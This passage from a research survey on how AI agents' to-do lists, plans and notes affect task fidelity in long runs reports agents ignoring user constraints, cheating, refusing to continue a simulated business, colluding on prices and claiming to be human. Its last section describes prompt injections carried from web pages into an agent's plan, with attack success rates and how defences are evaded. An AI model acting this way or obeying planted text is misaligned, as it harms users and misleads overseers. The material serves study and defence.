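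The summaries may be part of the reason. In one example session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails, so the agent's own account of its task contradicted the user's request. But the experiment had no condition that combined the repeated constraint with an accurate summary. Even with one, some agents might have deleted emails, for instance because they took "continue" as permission.

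A missing rule doesn't always explain a violation. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in its summary, in which case the violation would cause the omission.

Some evidence also favours recitation. Across Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries kept only 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations. Constraints repeated several times were more likely to survive. Most of the methods they tested did better on constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, though none kept more than 28.6%. The researchers noticed that the agent had sometimes restated these constraints while working, which gave the summariser another chance to pick them up. An accurate to-do list could help a requirement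 survive compaction in the same way.

No published experiment appears to test directly what an agent does when its own to-do list contradicts a user's request that is still in the context. Liu and colleagues altered the plans of coding agents, but those plans came from the scaffold and did not conflict with the bug reports. Game-playing agents have recorded false goals in their notes, but those cases have no controlled comparison. Researchers could test this directly by copying a run partway through, as in the three-way comparison proposed earlier, and changing one line of the list in one copy so that it contradicts the request. They would then see whether that agent broke the user's instruction more often.

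## What records of long runs show

Controlled experiments can make an agent's text contradict its instructions, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Researchers can estimate that rate by sampling steps from the records of many long runs. They can also read a single run closely to trace how a mistake got into the agent's notes and what effect it had there, though this does not show how common such mistakes are. The most useful rates so far come from runs of agents that build video games.

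### Game builds of a thousand model calls

Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, wrote specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words each for 108 browser games and had coding agents build the games from an empty folder. A build took about 1,000 model calls on average, and the harness compacted the agent's context several times. The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, GLM-5.3 in Zcode and Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI.

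These agents kept both a plan and progress notes. In a planning stage, a lead agent wrote a blueprint detailed down to individual files. An execution agent then assigned the tasks in the approved blueprint to sub-agents and recorded progress in a ledger that lasted for the whole build.

To check whether the agents stayed on task, the researchers went back through the logs. They counted as an operation any step in which the main agent did real work with a tool, such as editing a file. They cut each run into four quarters with equal numbers of operations and drew up to eight at random from each quarter, or about 8% of all operations. A reviewer, which was itself a Codex agent, then answered two questions about each one. Goal retention asks whether the operation still serves the task, including any change approved during the run. Plan adherence asks whether it follows the plan that the agent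 made before it started coding. The reviewer labelled each answer aligned, deviating or unclear, and both scores use the same formula:

Rate = aligned ÷ (aligned + deviating)

The table shows goal retention over full runs. The third column leaves out violations of rules about how to work, such as a rule against coding during the planning stage. The last column gives each agent's average score, out of 100, on tests of whether its games met the specification.

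| Agent | Goal retention | Without working-rule violations | Functional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 59.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99.9% | 64.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 99.3% | 59.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 100% | 51.2 |

None of the agents drifted from their goals as their runs went on. On the largest third of the tasks, Kimi K3's goal retention was lowest in the first quarter of its runs, at 84.5%, and rose to 96.2% by the last quarter, whereas forgetting would have made it fall.

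On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's plan adherence was 100% for the first half of a run, then fell to 96.2% in the third quarter and 91.4% in the last. Its goal retention stayed at 100% throughout. Nearly all of the work outside the plan still served the task, typically by implementing additions approved after the agent had written the plan.

GPT-6.1 Sol left the plan and kept to the task, even though the execution-stage prompt included an instruction to implement the approved plan. With strong entrenchment, the agent would instead have followed its plan to the end, and goal retention would have fallen wherever the plan and the task diverged.

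However, this evidence comes mainly from one agent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both measures in every quarter, so its plan and its task apparently never conflicted in the sampled operations, and we can't tell which it would have followed. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have copied the approved additions into its progress ledger. The researchers scored adherence only to the first plan, so an agent working from an updated list would have been scored as departing from its plan, even though it was following its own restatement of the goal, which in this case was accurate.

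### What the percentages leave out

Every agent in the study had a blueprint and a ledger. Without a comparison group that had neither, the study cannot show whether these records kept the agents on task or whether the agents would have stayed on task without them. Nobody was trying to push the agents off task either, unlike in the trading simulation, where messages and market returns favoured the wrong goal.

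The functional scores suggest a larger gap. Every sampled operation by GLM-5.3 served its task, yet its games earned only about half the available credit. The agent probably tried and failed to build some of the missing features, and it may have forgotten others. Goal retention can't distinguish these cases, because forgetting a requirement produces no operation that the reviewer could mark as deviating. In the export example, every step of writing the button would serve the user's request until the agent saved a file full of email addresses.

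The reviewer might never see that step, because only 8% of operations are sampled. Even if the reviewer read all of them, a single harmful operation in a run of 400 would lower goal retention by only 0.25 percentage points.

The scores also cover only the main agent. Sub-agents worked on individual tasks from the blueprint and depended on the main agent's account of what was needed, so a misleading restatement could do a lot of damage. Reviewers judged a smaller sample of the sub-agents' operations, but against the task each sub-agent had received. They often disagreed about whether the operations followed the plan, and Bai and colleagues left sub-agents out of the published rates.

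Reviewers agreed better about the main agent's goal, though less well than the raw figure suggests. A second reviewer judged a random fifth of the sampled operations and gave the same goal label 92.3% of the time. Since nearly all the labels were "aligned", two reviewers would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

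Bai and colleagues report that reviewers disagreed on 7.7% of operations, with a kappa of 0.443, which implies chance agreement of about 86%. That disagreement rate is almost twice the highest deviation rate in the table, so the small differences between agents mean little. A second reviewer rechecked every operation the first had marked as deviating but only a random fifth of those marked as aligned, so missed deviations were more likely to survive than false alarms.

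The result is still useful evidence about large failures, because even a rough reviewer would have noticed if agents had regularly spent the last quarter of a build on the wrong game or on a plan that no longer fitted the task. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent forgot a single constraint.

### Scoring the goal and the plan separately

Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections give one score for success. Bai and colleagues drew their two questions partly from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which divides an agent's performance into its goal, plan and actions. Goal fulfilment measures whether the result satisfies the user. Plan quality measures whether the plan suits the goal, and plan adherence measures whether the agent carried it out. If the plan is bad, a high adherence score is a bad sign, because it means the agent followed that plan.

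The two papers use similar names for different measurements. A half-finished game would score poorly on goal fulfilment but could have perfect goal retention if everything the agent did was relevant. Jia and colleagues also allow adherence to be measured against a revised plan, whereas Bai and colleagues always measure it against the first plan. If GPT-6.1 Sol had written the approved additions into its plan, much of its apparent departure would disappear under Jia and colleagues' definition.

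Another measure, logical consistency, includes whether the agent completed every to-do item it set for itself. This detects agents that forget items, but it might also penalise an agent that drops an item for good reason, such as when the user no longer wants it.

Jia and colleagues used a separate model judge for each measure and compared the judges' findings with errors that people had marked in the logs. On 59 test runs of a web research system, these specialised judges found 267 of 281 errors, or 95%. A single judge with one general prompt found at most 154, or 55%. This supports scoring the goal and the plan separately, although a judge that catches most errors may also raise false alarms.

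Plan quality was difficult to judge. The plan-quality judge found 52.4% of the errors with hand-written prompts and 76.2% with an automatically improved prompt. It was also the least consistent judge when the researchers repeated its evaluations. This makes entrenchment harder to detect, because high plan adherence is only worrying if someone can tell that the plan is wrong.

The researchers used three collections of runs, and in two of them the logs did not include the agent's plan. They could check those runs for wasted effort and inconsistent steps, but could not measure how closely the agent followed its plan. Log studies are therefore easiest to do on agents that keep written plans, and can show less about agents that do not.

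### An item that did not exist

Case reports can show how an agent comes to pursue a wrong goal. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, describes a well-documented case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue on a public stream. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the harness and kept changing it during the first run. The system prompt gave the agent the goal of beating the game.

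The agent also maintained its own primary, secondary and tertiary goals, along with others, such as goals for exploration and contingency plans. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed the existing summaries. Another instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out false beliefs.

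In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants tea instead. Pokémon Blue has no tea, but Gemini's training data also covered the remakes, and at several points the agent wrongly concluded that it needed some. It spent many hours looking for tea or trying to give it to the guard.

The error therefore came from training, not from a bad paraphrase of the developer's request. The agent kept trying to beat the game, which does require getting past the guard. It was wrong about the next step, and its own records helped the mistake persist. The team describes cases of "context poisoning", in which false information about the game enters the goals, the summary and other parts of the context. The agent can then fixate on impossible or irrelevant goals, and the error can take a very long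 time to undo.

In this harness, once a false belief had entered the goals, the next summary could repeat it, and a later compression could preserve it after the original mistake had left the context. Correcting one copy would leave the others in place. The critic read the same context as the agent, so it was not an independent check, and the team says that some fixations came from the critic itself.

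The goals list has often been blamed for the agent's fixation on impossible goals. In *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, the commentator dbreunig wrote that a hallucination in the list would leave the model fixated on such goals. The team also names the summary and the critic, and connects the fixations with the agent's tendency to repeat itself. In what the team calls an anecdotal observation, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. How much the list contributed can't be determined without a run in which the same agent kept no goals list.

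Persistence also helped the agent when its goal was right. After it lost to a gym leader who uses Water-type Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that were strong against hers, then won the rematch. The agent also completed several sequences that required it to find an item, catch a Pokémon that could use it, add that Pokémon to the team and teach it a move. It finished the game after 813 hours. An agent that dropped goals at the first setback would not have kept pursuing the tea, but it probably would not have finished the game either.

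For the second run, the developer tried to prevent false beliefs by prompting the agent to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have worked at least partly, because the agent avoided several of its earlier hallucinations, but it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge in a few important places. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. The new prompt can't explain all of that reduction, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and had the finished harness from the start.

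The fix shows how to keep an error out of the records, which is easier than removing it later. It also depended on someone recognising the problem. The developer could tell that Pokémon Blue has no tea, but a user who gives an agent an unfamiliar job may not be able to spot a similar error.

### A business that the agent declared dead

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes another kind of fixation. The agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. The work was simple: email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. During a run, the model could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes in three places, including a scratchpad.

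Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, often after the same small mistake. Suppliers gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. It told a sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have waited until the afternoon, but it went looking for a much larger problem instead.

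In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also got a rule wrong. The simulation ended if the agent could not pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row, but the agent believed it would fail after 10 days without a sale. It announced the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the harness sent it a reminder to continue its mission. The agent answered that "the business is dead" and that it had no mission to continue. The reminders continued, and the agent was still refusing when the run ended almost 700 messages later.

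This is evidence that an agent's own account of its situation can override a recent reminder. But the reminder was poor, because it referred to the mission without stating it and didn't correct the agent's false belief that the business had closed. By then the context also contained many of the agent's refusals, and imitation of these could explain the later refusals just as well as the false belief could.

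The scratchpad does not seem to have caused the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in it every day but never read the summaries back, so they entered its context only when it wrote them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped the model reason. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the scratchpad heavily and sold almost nothing.

A full context alone does not explain why the agents failed. Across nine models, the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching the limit. In tests that varied how much history GPT-4o mini could see, it did worse with more.

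In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after announcing at message 245 that its business had failed. It first spent hundreds of messages complaining or writing stories about itself, and the repeated instruction to continue did not correct its belief that the business was over. Around message 1,081, it reread an email and noticed from the date that the supplier had sent it after the agent tried to stock the machine. The goods had arrived late. The agent then told its sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

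### Rules that agents wrote and then ignored

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a newer business simulation, depends much more on notes. An agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, taking on contracts and assigning eight employees to them. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation, but the agent can write to a scratchpad. The harness inserts the scratchpad into the system prompt at every turn, so the agent's notes always appear alongside the operator's instructions.

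Some clients are traps who at least triple the work after the agent accepts a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent has to notice a pattern of failures and remember which clients to avoid. Companies start with $200,000. Each of the 12 models had three runs.

Some agents saved their businesses by keeping notes on bad clients. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had usually identified the bad clients by turn 25. It ended with an average of $1.27 million, the most of any model. The three most successful models recorded rules against these clients and accepted their contracts at about a quarter of the rate of the next best model. Agents without such notes could still look up each client's history with a tool, but they had to think of doing so.

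He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the published rate of scratchpad writing and final funds is about 0.66. Among the nine models below the top three, it is only 0.33. The top three also did other things more often, such as inspecting contracts, so the comparison cannot show how much their notes helped.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as Opus but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it recorded a correct formula for checking whether the staff could meet a deadline and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Later it stopped updating the scratchpad, which still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

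The researchers see this as a failure to act on sound reasoning. But the system prompt told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet's new rule contradicted its instructions, and it may have followed the instructions instead. Opus also wrote a rule about taking one task at a time, and ran two on average. The operator's overall goal was to make money and avoid bankruptcy, and the agent that kept closer to its own rule served that goal better. So following a restated rule is not always a failure, even when the rule departs from the operator's suggested method.

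Even Opus once accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had about a month of money left, then, with six days left, took a contract from a client whose jobs had always failed. Both agents had their warnings in front of them at every turn and acted against them. These cases are evidence against assuming that what an agent writes about its goal will control what it does next, and against relying on recitation, since a correct and prominent note was not enough.

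### How newer models fare

The worst breakdowns in these records involve models from 2024 and early 2025. In the original Vending-Bench, even the best model could lose touch with its task within three simulated weeks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the test that lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored $8,017 on it, compared with a previous best of $5,478, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Andon Labs, which makes the benchmark, said at the time that the best models no longer struggled to stay coherent over long runs, and that Opus 4.6 stood out for skills such as negotiating and setting prices.

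By August 2026, attention had moved to how the agents behaved towards each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. They began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents apparently kept pursuing profit well enough, but their final balances don't show whether they also kept to any limits on how to earn it.

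Real deployments are harder to interpret because developers change several things at once. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a modified Claude run a real shop, where it lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second phase, they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the agent's instructions, so any improvement could have come from either change.

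The game-building logs remain the best evidence about current models. Like the newer business results, they show that gross loss of the goal has become rare in long runs without deliberate interference. The YC-Bench runs from April 2026 show that smaller failures persisted, including stale notes and rules that an agent wrote down and then broke. None of these records shows whether, over a long run, an agent keeps following a user's explicit correction or returns to its old list.

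## What developers of deployed agents report

Companies that sell agents see far more long runs than researchers can sample, and several have reconsidered their to-do lists. Manus and Amp dropped theirs, Anthropic turned its list tools off by default for newer models, and Ona kept its list but redesigned it. Their reasons were partly about whether an agent remembers its task, but also about cost and what users see on the screen.

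### Manus moves the plan to a separate agent

In a July 2025 post, Ji presented the `todo.md` file as a deliberate technique for keeping Manus on task. By October, Manus no longer used it. In a talk with LangChain, recorded in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, he said the file wasted a lot of turns. In the logs of some tasks from March or April, he said, "maybe one third" of the actions were updates to it. This was a spoken estimate about a period before the July post. A third would be about 17 of the 50 calls in a typical Manus task.

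Manus replaced the file with a planner, a separate agent that the main agent calls as a tool. The advantages, according to Ji, are that the planner can review the work from an outside perspective and that Manus can use a different model for planning. He also said that `todo.md` "still works" and can give good results. He objected to the waste, so the change is poor evidence that recitation fails to keep an agent on task.

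A planner could also correct a bad restatement, depending on what it reads. Some of Manus's sub-agents receive only a short instruction, while others see the main agent's whole history. In the export example, the planner could notice that the list lacks the rule about email addresses only if it saw the user's message and not just the main agent's account of the job. Ji did not say whether the planner sees the whole history.

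### What a rewritten list costs

Suppose an agent's list is 300 tokens long and the agent rewrites it at each of 50 calls. The agent writes 50 × 300 = 15,000 output tokens. If every copy stays in the context, the model reads the first copy again at 49 later calls, the next copy at 48, and so on:

300 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 300 × 1,225 = 367,500 tokens of re-reading

Prompt caching makes most of this re-reading cheap. The provider briefly stores its computation from earlier prompts and charges much less for the part of a new prompt that can reuse it.

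Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached reads.

Each copy of the list is therefore billed at the output price when the agent writes it, at the storage price on the next call, and at the cached price after that. In the table, the storage price for Fable 5.2 is assumed to be 1.25 times the input price, which is the ratio for Opus 5.5.

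| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the list (15,000 tokens) | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Storing each copy at the next call (14,700 tokens) | $0.07 | $0.15 |
| Reading stored copies (352,800 tokens) | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Total with caching | $0.44 | $0.82 |
| Total without caching | $1.77 | $3.54 |

Re-reading makes up more than four fifths of the total cost unless caching is used, in which case most of the cost comes from writing. The harness that Fan and colleagues tested keeps only the latest copy of the plan. On Opus 5.5 this would save about seven cents of re-reading over the 50 calls, so the better reason to remove old copies is that the model may imitate them.

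The extra turns spent updating a list can cost more than writing it. Suppose 17 of the 50 calls only update the list, and the context averages 50,000 tokens. Writing the 17 lists costs about $0.10 on Opus 5.5, but the model also has to read the entire context each time. That adds up to 850,000 tokens, or $0.17 at the cached price. The user also waits for 17 more replies. An agent can avoid much of this by updating the list in the same turn as other work.

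These figures assume that the cache never expires. Anthropic keeps stored text for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price. If the cache expires during a slow test suite, storing a 50,000-token context again costs $0.25, more than half the cost of the list over the whole run. In November 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a background sub-agent stops waiting for a shell command after three minutes, to keep the cache from expiring.

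A list can also shorten the run enough to offset the tokens it uses, as it did for the two strongest models on bug-fixing tasks in the ablation by Fan and colleagues. Counting the tokens in the list measures only its overhead and leaves out any savings from a shorter run.

### Amp and Claude Code drop the list

The company behind the coding agent Amp added a to-do feature in mid-2025. Its early 2026 announcement, *TODOs Are Done*, says the feature kept the agent on track and showed users its progress. The company removed the feature after finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could track its own work in a single thread. The list had taken time and tokens to write and had taken up space on the screen.

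Unlike Ji's account, Amp's announcement is direct testimony against the idea that lists help steer the agent, though only for one model. It also supports the earlier use of lists, since Amp found the feature "very useful" with 2025 models. The announcement gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how closely Amp compared runs with and without the list, or whether it checked anything besides whether the agent finished.

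Anthropic changed Claude Code's to-do list tools twice in 2026. In May, version 2.1.142 replaced TodoWrite, which handled the whole list, with four tools that handle single tasks, according to *Todo リスト* in Anthropic's Japanese documentation. On 14 August, Anthropic withdrew all of these tools from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models, though a setting brings them back. It now tells developers who build on Claude Code to restore the tools only if their own software reads the tool calls to keep a log or display progress.

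Ishikawa, an engineer at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, published a rare before-and-after measurement in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026). Without its task-tracking tools, the agent finished the same job in five turns instead of seven. Output fell from 2,286 tokens to 1,373, and the cost fell from $0.405 to $0.323, a saving of 20% that the article rounds to 25%. With the tools, the agent had made ten calls to create and update tasks in seven turns, so it must have made some of those calls in the same turn.

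This was a single short task, and the article does not compare the quality of the results. A list is mostly overhead on a seven-turn job, when the user's request is still recent in the context. On a job of several hundred turns, the saving could be larger or smaller, and fixing a requirement the agent skipped could easily cost more than eight cents.

Ishikawa also noticed that Claude now explains its plan in prose before it proceeds. So the agent still restates its goal, but in an ordinary message, where a mistake could mislead it just as a mistake in a list could. The user also no longer has a fixed list to check against the request.

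Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) attributes such removals to a general problem with harnesses, which contain assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself that go out of date as models improve. Ji expressed a similar view in 2025, after Manus had rebuilt its agent five times in about seven months. He said its biggest improvements came from removing things.

### Ona and others keep it

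Ona, which also makes a coding agent, made the opposite change. Its engineer Thomas Schubart explains the decision in *Tackling Agent Reliability* (2026). The agent had seven tools for managing its list, including separate ones for adding, labelling and completing items. He replaced them with one tool that rewrites the complete list on every update, a design close to the one Anthropic abandoned two months later.

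Separate tools save tokens and leave the other items untouched when one changes, which matters if rewriting the whole list loses details. Ona found that seven tools gave the agent too many ways to make a mistake, such as picking the wrong tool or calling them in the wrong order. A single tool removed those errors. It also simplified the display, because each call contains the entire current list and the interface no longer has to reconstruct it from a series of changes.

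Schubart agrees with Amp that models "don't strictly need a ToDo tool to stay on track". Ona uses the list mainly to hide detail. Its interface groups the agent's messages and tool calls under the agent's current to-do item, and users see them only if they expand that item.

But he also reports that agents drift from their instructions over long tasks, however clear the instructions are. To counter this, Ona's harness regularly inserts messages, hidden from the user, that remind the agent of its remaining work and prompt it to keep the list up to date. If the agent misuses the tool, the harness rejects the call and returns an explanation.

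The two statements are consistent if much of the drift is in the list itself. An agent may do the user's work well but forget to tick off an item, leaving the display wrong. At least some of the reminders are meant to keep the list accurate. Schubart gives no rates of drift before and after he added the reminders, so their effect on the user's task is unknown.

Autohand's *Todo Lists* also recommends to-do lists to developers who build on its coding agent, both to structure multi-step work and to show what remains. In the webinar with Ji, Lance Martin of LangChain described reciting the goal at one chosen point instead of at every step. LangChain's open-source research agent starts by writing a brief, which is its own wording of the request, and stores it outside the message history. After search results have filled the agent's context, the harness can add the brief back at the end, just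 before the agent writes its report. Martin said the agent ranked in the top ten on a research benchmark, but he did not separate the brief's contribution from that of the rest of the design.

### Recovery, coordination and display

A model that can remember its task without a list may still need a record after an interruption. At Ona, interrupted agents sometimes resumed work without marking the right items as in progress. Ona now uses the harness to tell the agent that the user has interrupted it, and that it must evaluate the new request and make the list match the current state of the task.

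This is the closest any of these developers comes to addressing entrenchment. If a user interrupts the export job to say that the file must also leave out phone numbers, the old list becomes incomplete, and Ona's message prompts the agent to revise it before continuing. Schubart describes the change as a fix for the list's status and doesn't report whether agents had been ignoring new requests.

When Manus summarises a long context, it has the model fill in a form with set fields, such as the user's goal, the files modified and where the agent left off. Ji found that this worked better than free-form summaries. The model is therefore still asked to restate the goal, even without `todo.md`. Having a field for the goal makes the model less likely to omit it entirely, but the model could still leave out a constraint such as the email rule.

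In May 2026, Anthropic also introduced a `/goal` command in Claude Code, which keeps the agent working until a completion condition holds. In August, a week after withdrawing the agent's list tools, Anthropic made Claude Code restore an active goal when the user resumes an old session from its menu.

But restoring old text can also cause errors. The same August release changed the reminder that Claude Code shows after compaction so that the original arguments of a skill (a packaged set of instructions) "are not re-run as a new request". Presumably the agent had treated a reminder of past work as a new request. Even an exact copy of the user's request needs a note saying whether the work is still to be done.

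Agents that work together need a written record because they don't share a context. In Claude Code's agent teams, as Anthropic describes them, a lead session assigns tasks to other sessions, each with its own context window. A teammate that never saw the user's request has only the lead's description of its task, so a better memory in the lead wouldn't help it. In mid-2026 Anthropic changed sub-agents to treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal direction, but never as the user's approval. This limits what a mistaken lead can authorise, but it doesn't help when the lead forgets to pass on a rule.

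The last purpose is to show users what the agent is doing. *The Coding Agent Metagame*, by a developer who worked on OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, describes a product designed to leave the agent alone for long periods. That tended to improve the code but did little to make users confident that the agent was doing the right thing. The team showed users the agent's terminal commands, which the developer considers much harder to follow than completed to-do items.

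A display that is easy to read can still mislead. At Ona, the agent sometimes asked the user a question in an ordinary message, and the interface hid it inside a list item. The interface could hide final results in the same way. Schubart fixed both problems with further prompts and a visual alert. A list can also be complete and up to date but still wrong. In the export example, the user would see five items turn green, but would have to open the right one to find out that the agent was writing out email addresses.

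### Experience without published comparisons

Developers' reports provide some evidence because developers face the consequences of their design choices. If removing the list had made agents abandon jobs halfway through, Amp's and Anthropic's users would probably have complained. Manus asks users to rate every completed session from one to five stars, and also uses automated tests and human reviewers. But Ji published none of these results for the move from `todo.md` to the planner.

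All of these companies have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic profits if customers believe its new models need less help, Classmethod resells Anthropic's products, and Ona has built its interface around the list it defends. But some incentives also work against these claims. Anthropic bills many customers by the token, so a change that cuts output also cuts some of its revenue, and Ji was qualifying advice that had made his own post well known.

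The reports against lists also overlap, because Amp and Anthropic are both describing Claude models. They seem to disagree about when the list became unnecessary. Amp removed it with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic still provides the tools by default for every Claude model up to Opus 4.7. A default setting is weak evidence of what a particular model needs, however. Anthropic may have left older models as they were to avoid disrupting customers. It also withholds the tools from any model that Claude Code does not recognise, and it cannot have tested each of those.

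The ablation by Fan and colleagues is consistent with this for capable models. But their weakest model did much worse without a list, so a developer who uses a small, cheap model should test Amp's decision before copying it.

Companies soon get complaints when an agent stops early or forgets a feature, but they may not hear about a broken constraint. An agent that adds the export button but puts customers' email addresses in the exported file may get a five-star rating if nobody has opened the file yet. None of these developers reports how often their agents broke a user's constraint before and after the change.

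## Attacks that plant instructions in plans and notes

A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, that a model treats as an instruction. Recitation can make an injection last, because once an agent has copied the text into its plan or notes, it rereads it as its own intention, perhaps long after the original has left the context. Researchers have measured this effect with edited plans, compaction summaries and memory files, but not with a to-do list that the agent keeps with its own tool.

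### From a web page into the plan

Suppose the agent adding the export button reads an online tutorial about spreadsheet files. The tutorial contains an instruction for AI agents to put the tutorial's name in the first row of every file they create. The added name would be harmless, but the user did not ask for it.

At step 12, the tutorial page enters the context as a tool result, so the harness still has a record of where the text came from. At step 13, the agent rewrites its to-do list and adds an item about a title row. That item is now part of the agent's own message and doesn't mention the tutorial, and every later copy of the list repeats it. Around step 60, compaction removes the page but keeps the list in the summary. When the work is finished, the agent writes in its progress notes that exported files begin with a title row. A week later, the agent reads the notes in a new session,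 mistakes the title row for a company convention and adds one to another page's export.

The agent could have dropped the instruction at any of these points, but each rereading also gave it another chance to follow the instruction. If a model follows such an item 2% of the time that it reads it, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 independent readings is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The actual risk would be lower because real readings are not independent, and a model that ignores an item once will probably ignore it again.

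An open-source add-on called planning-with-files gives coding agents a set of planning files like those of Manus. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *planning-with-files* (2026), a security audit from February, rated the add-on high risk. The add-on put the plan file into the context before every shell command and file edit, without marking where the file began and ended. The auditor based the rating on how the software works and did not measure how often an attack would succeed.

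### Planted steps in a web agent's plan

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two web-browsing agents that ran on GPT-4o. Agent-E has a planner that divides the user's request into steps, then reviews and adjusts the plan after each one. Browser-use has no separate planner and chooses its next step from the user's goal and a stored record of the run. The researchers added text directly to Agent-E's plan or Browser-use's record, without changing the user's request or the web pages.

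The tests on Agent-E covered four kinds of attack, with 15 tasks of each kind and five runs per task. Planted steps related to the user's task changed the agent's answers to questions of opinion in 94.7% of runs, but to questions of fact in only 18.7%. They made the agent advertise a product in 78.7% of runs and send private data to an outside site in 35.6%. Connecting the planted step more closely to the user's request raised the rate for private data to 53.3%. Unrelated steps changed answers to opinion questions in 70.7% of runs, but never changed answers to questions of fact or made the agent send private data.

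Agent-E's planner compares the steps with the user's request and rejects obvious mismatches, which helps to explain the pattern. The request protected the agent much less when it left room for choice than when it had one correct answer, as a factual question does. The user who wanted an export button didn't mention title rows, so an item about adding one would not look out of place.

A second benchmark, with 45 browsing tasks, compared planted steps with ordinary injections on web pages. The attacker always wanted the user's private data. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents tested, Agent-E and Browser-use. The researchers then put markers around web content, told the agents that anything inside the markers was data, and added safety rules to the system prompt. These defences made web-page injections succeed far less often, but planted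 steps still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and up to 63% on Browser-use.

The markers surrounded the web content and not the plan, so they unsurprisingly did little to protect the plan. The result still matters for recitation because text can avoid a defence of this kind by moving from a page into the agent's own records. However, Patlan and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to those records and did not test whether text from a web page could get into the plan.

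Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, reports an even larger gap for a mix of commercial and open models. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when they planted a step in the agent's plan, and 1.8% of the time when they put instructions in tool output. But Wang restored the planted step whenever the agent revised its plan, so the results do not show whether the agents would have kept it themselves.

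*PlanFlip* (2026) studies attacks that reach an agent's plan through outside text it reads while planning. The attacks look like ordinary documents or tool results, and a keyword filter detected none of them. One successful injection can affect every subtask, because the planner writes them all. *PEAR* (2025) compared attacks on the planner's prompt with attacks on the prompt of the executor, the agent that carries out the plan. For harmful tasks with GPT models, corrupting the planner succeeded in 84.4% of cases and corrupting the executor in 70.9%. With Gemini models, both figures were about 85%, so the planner is not always the weaker point.

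Outside text can also arrive as a to-do list. One entry point in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks, is a shared team to-do file with hidden instructions. An agent that copies such a file into its own list would be doing much of what the user wanted.

### Planted text in compaction summaries

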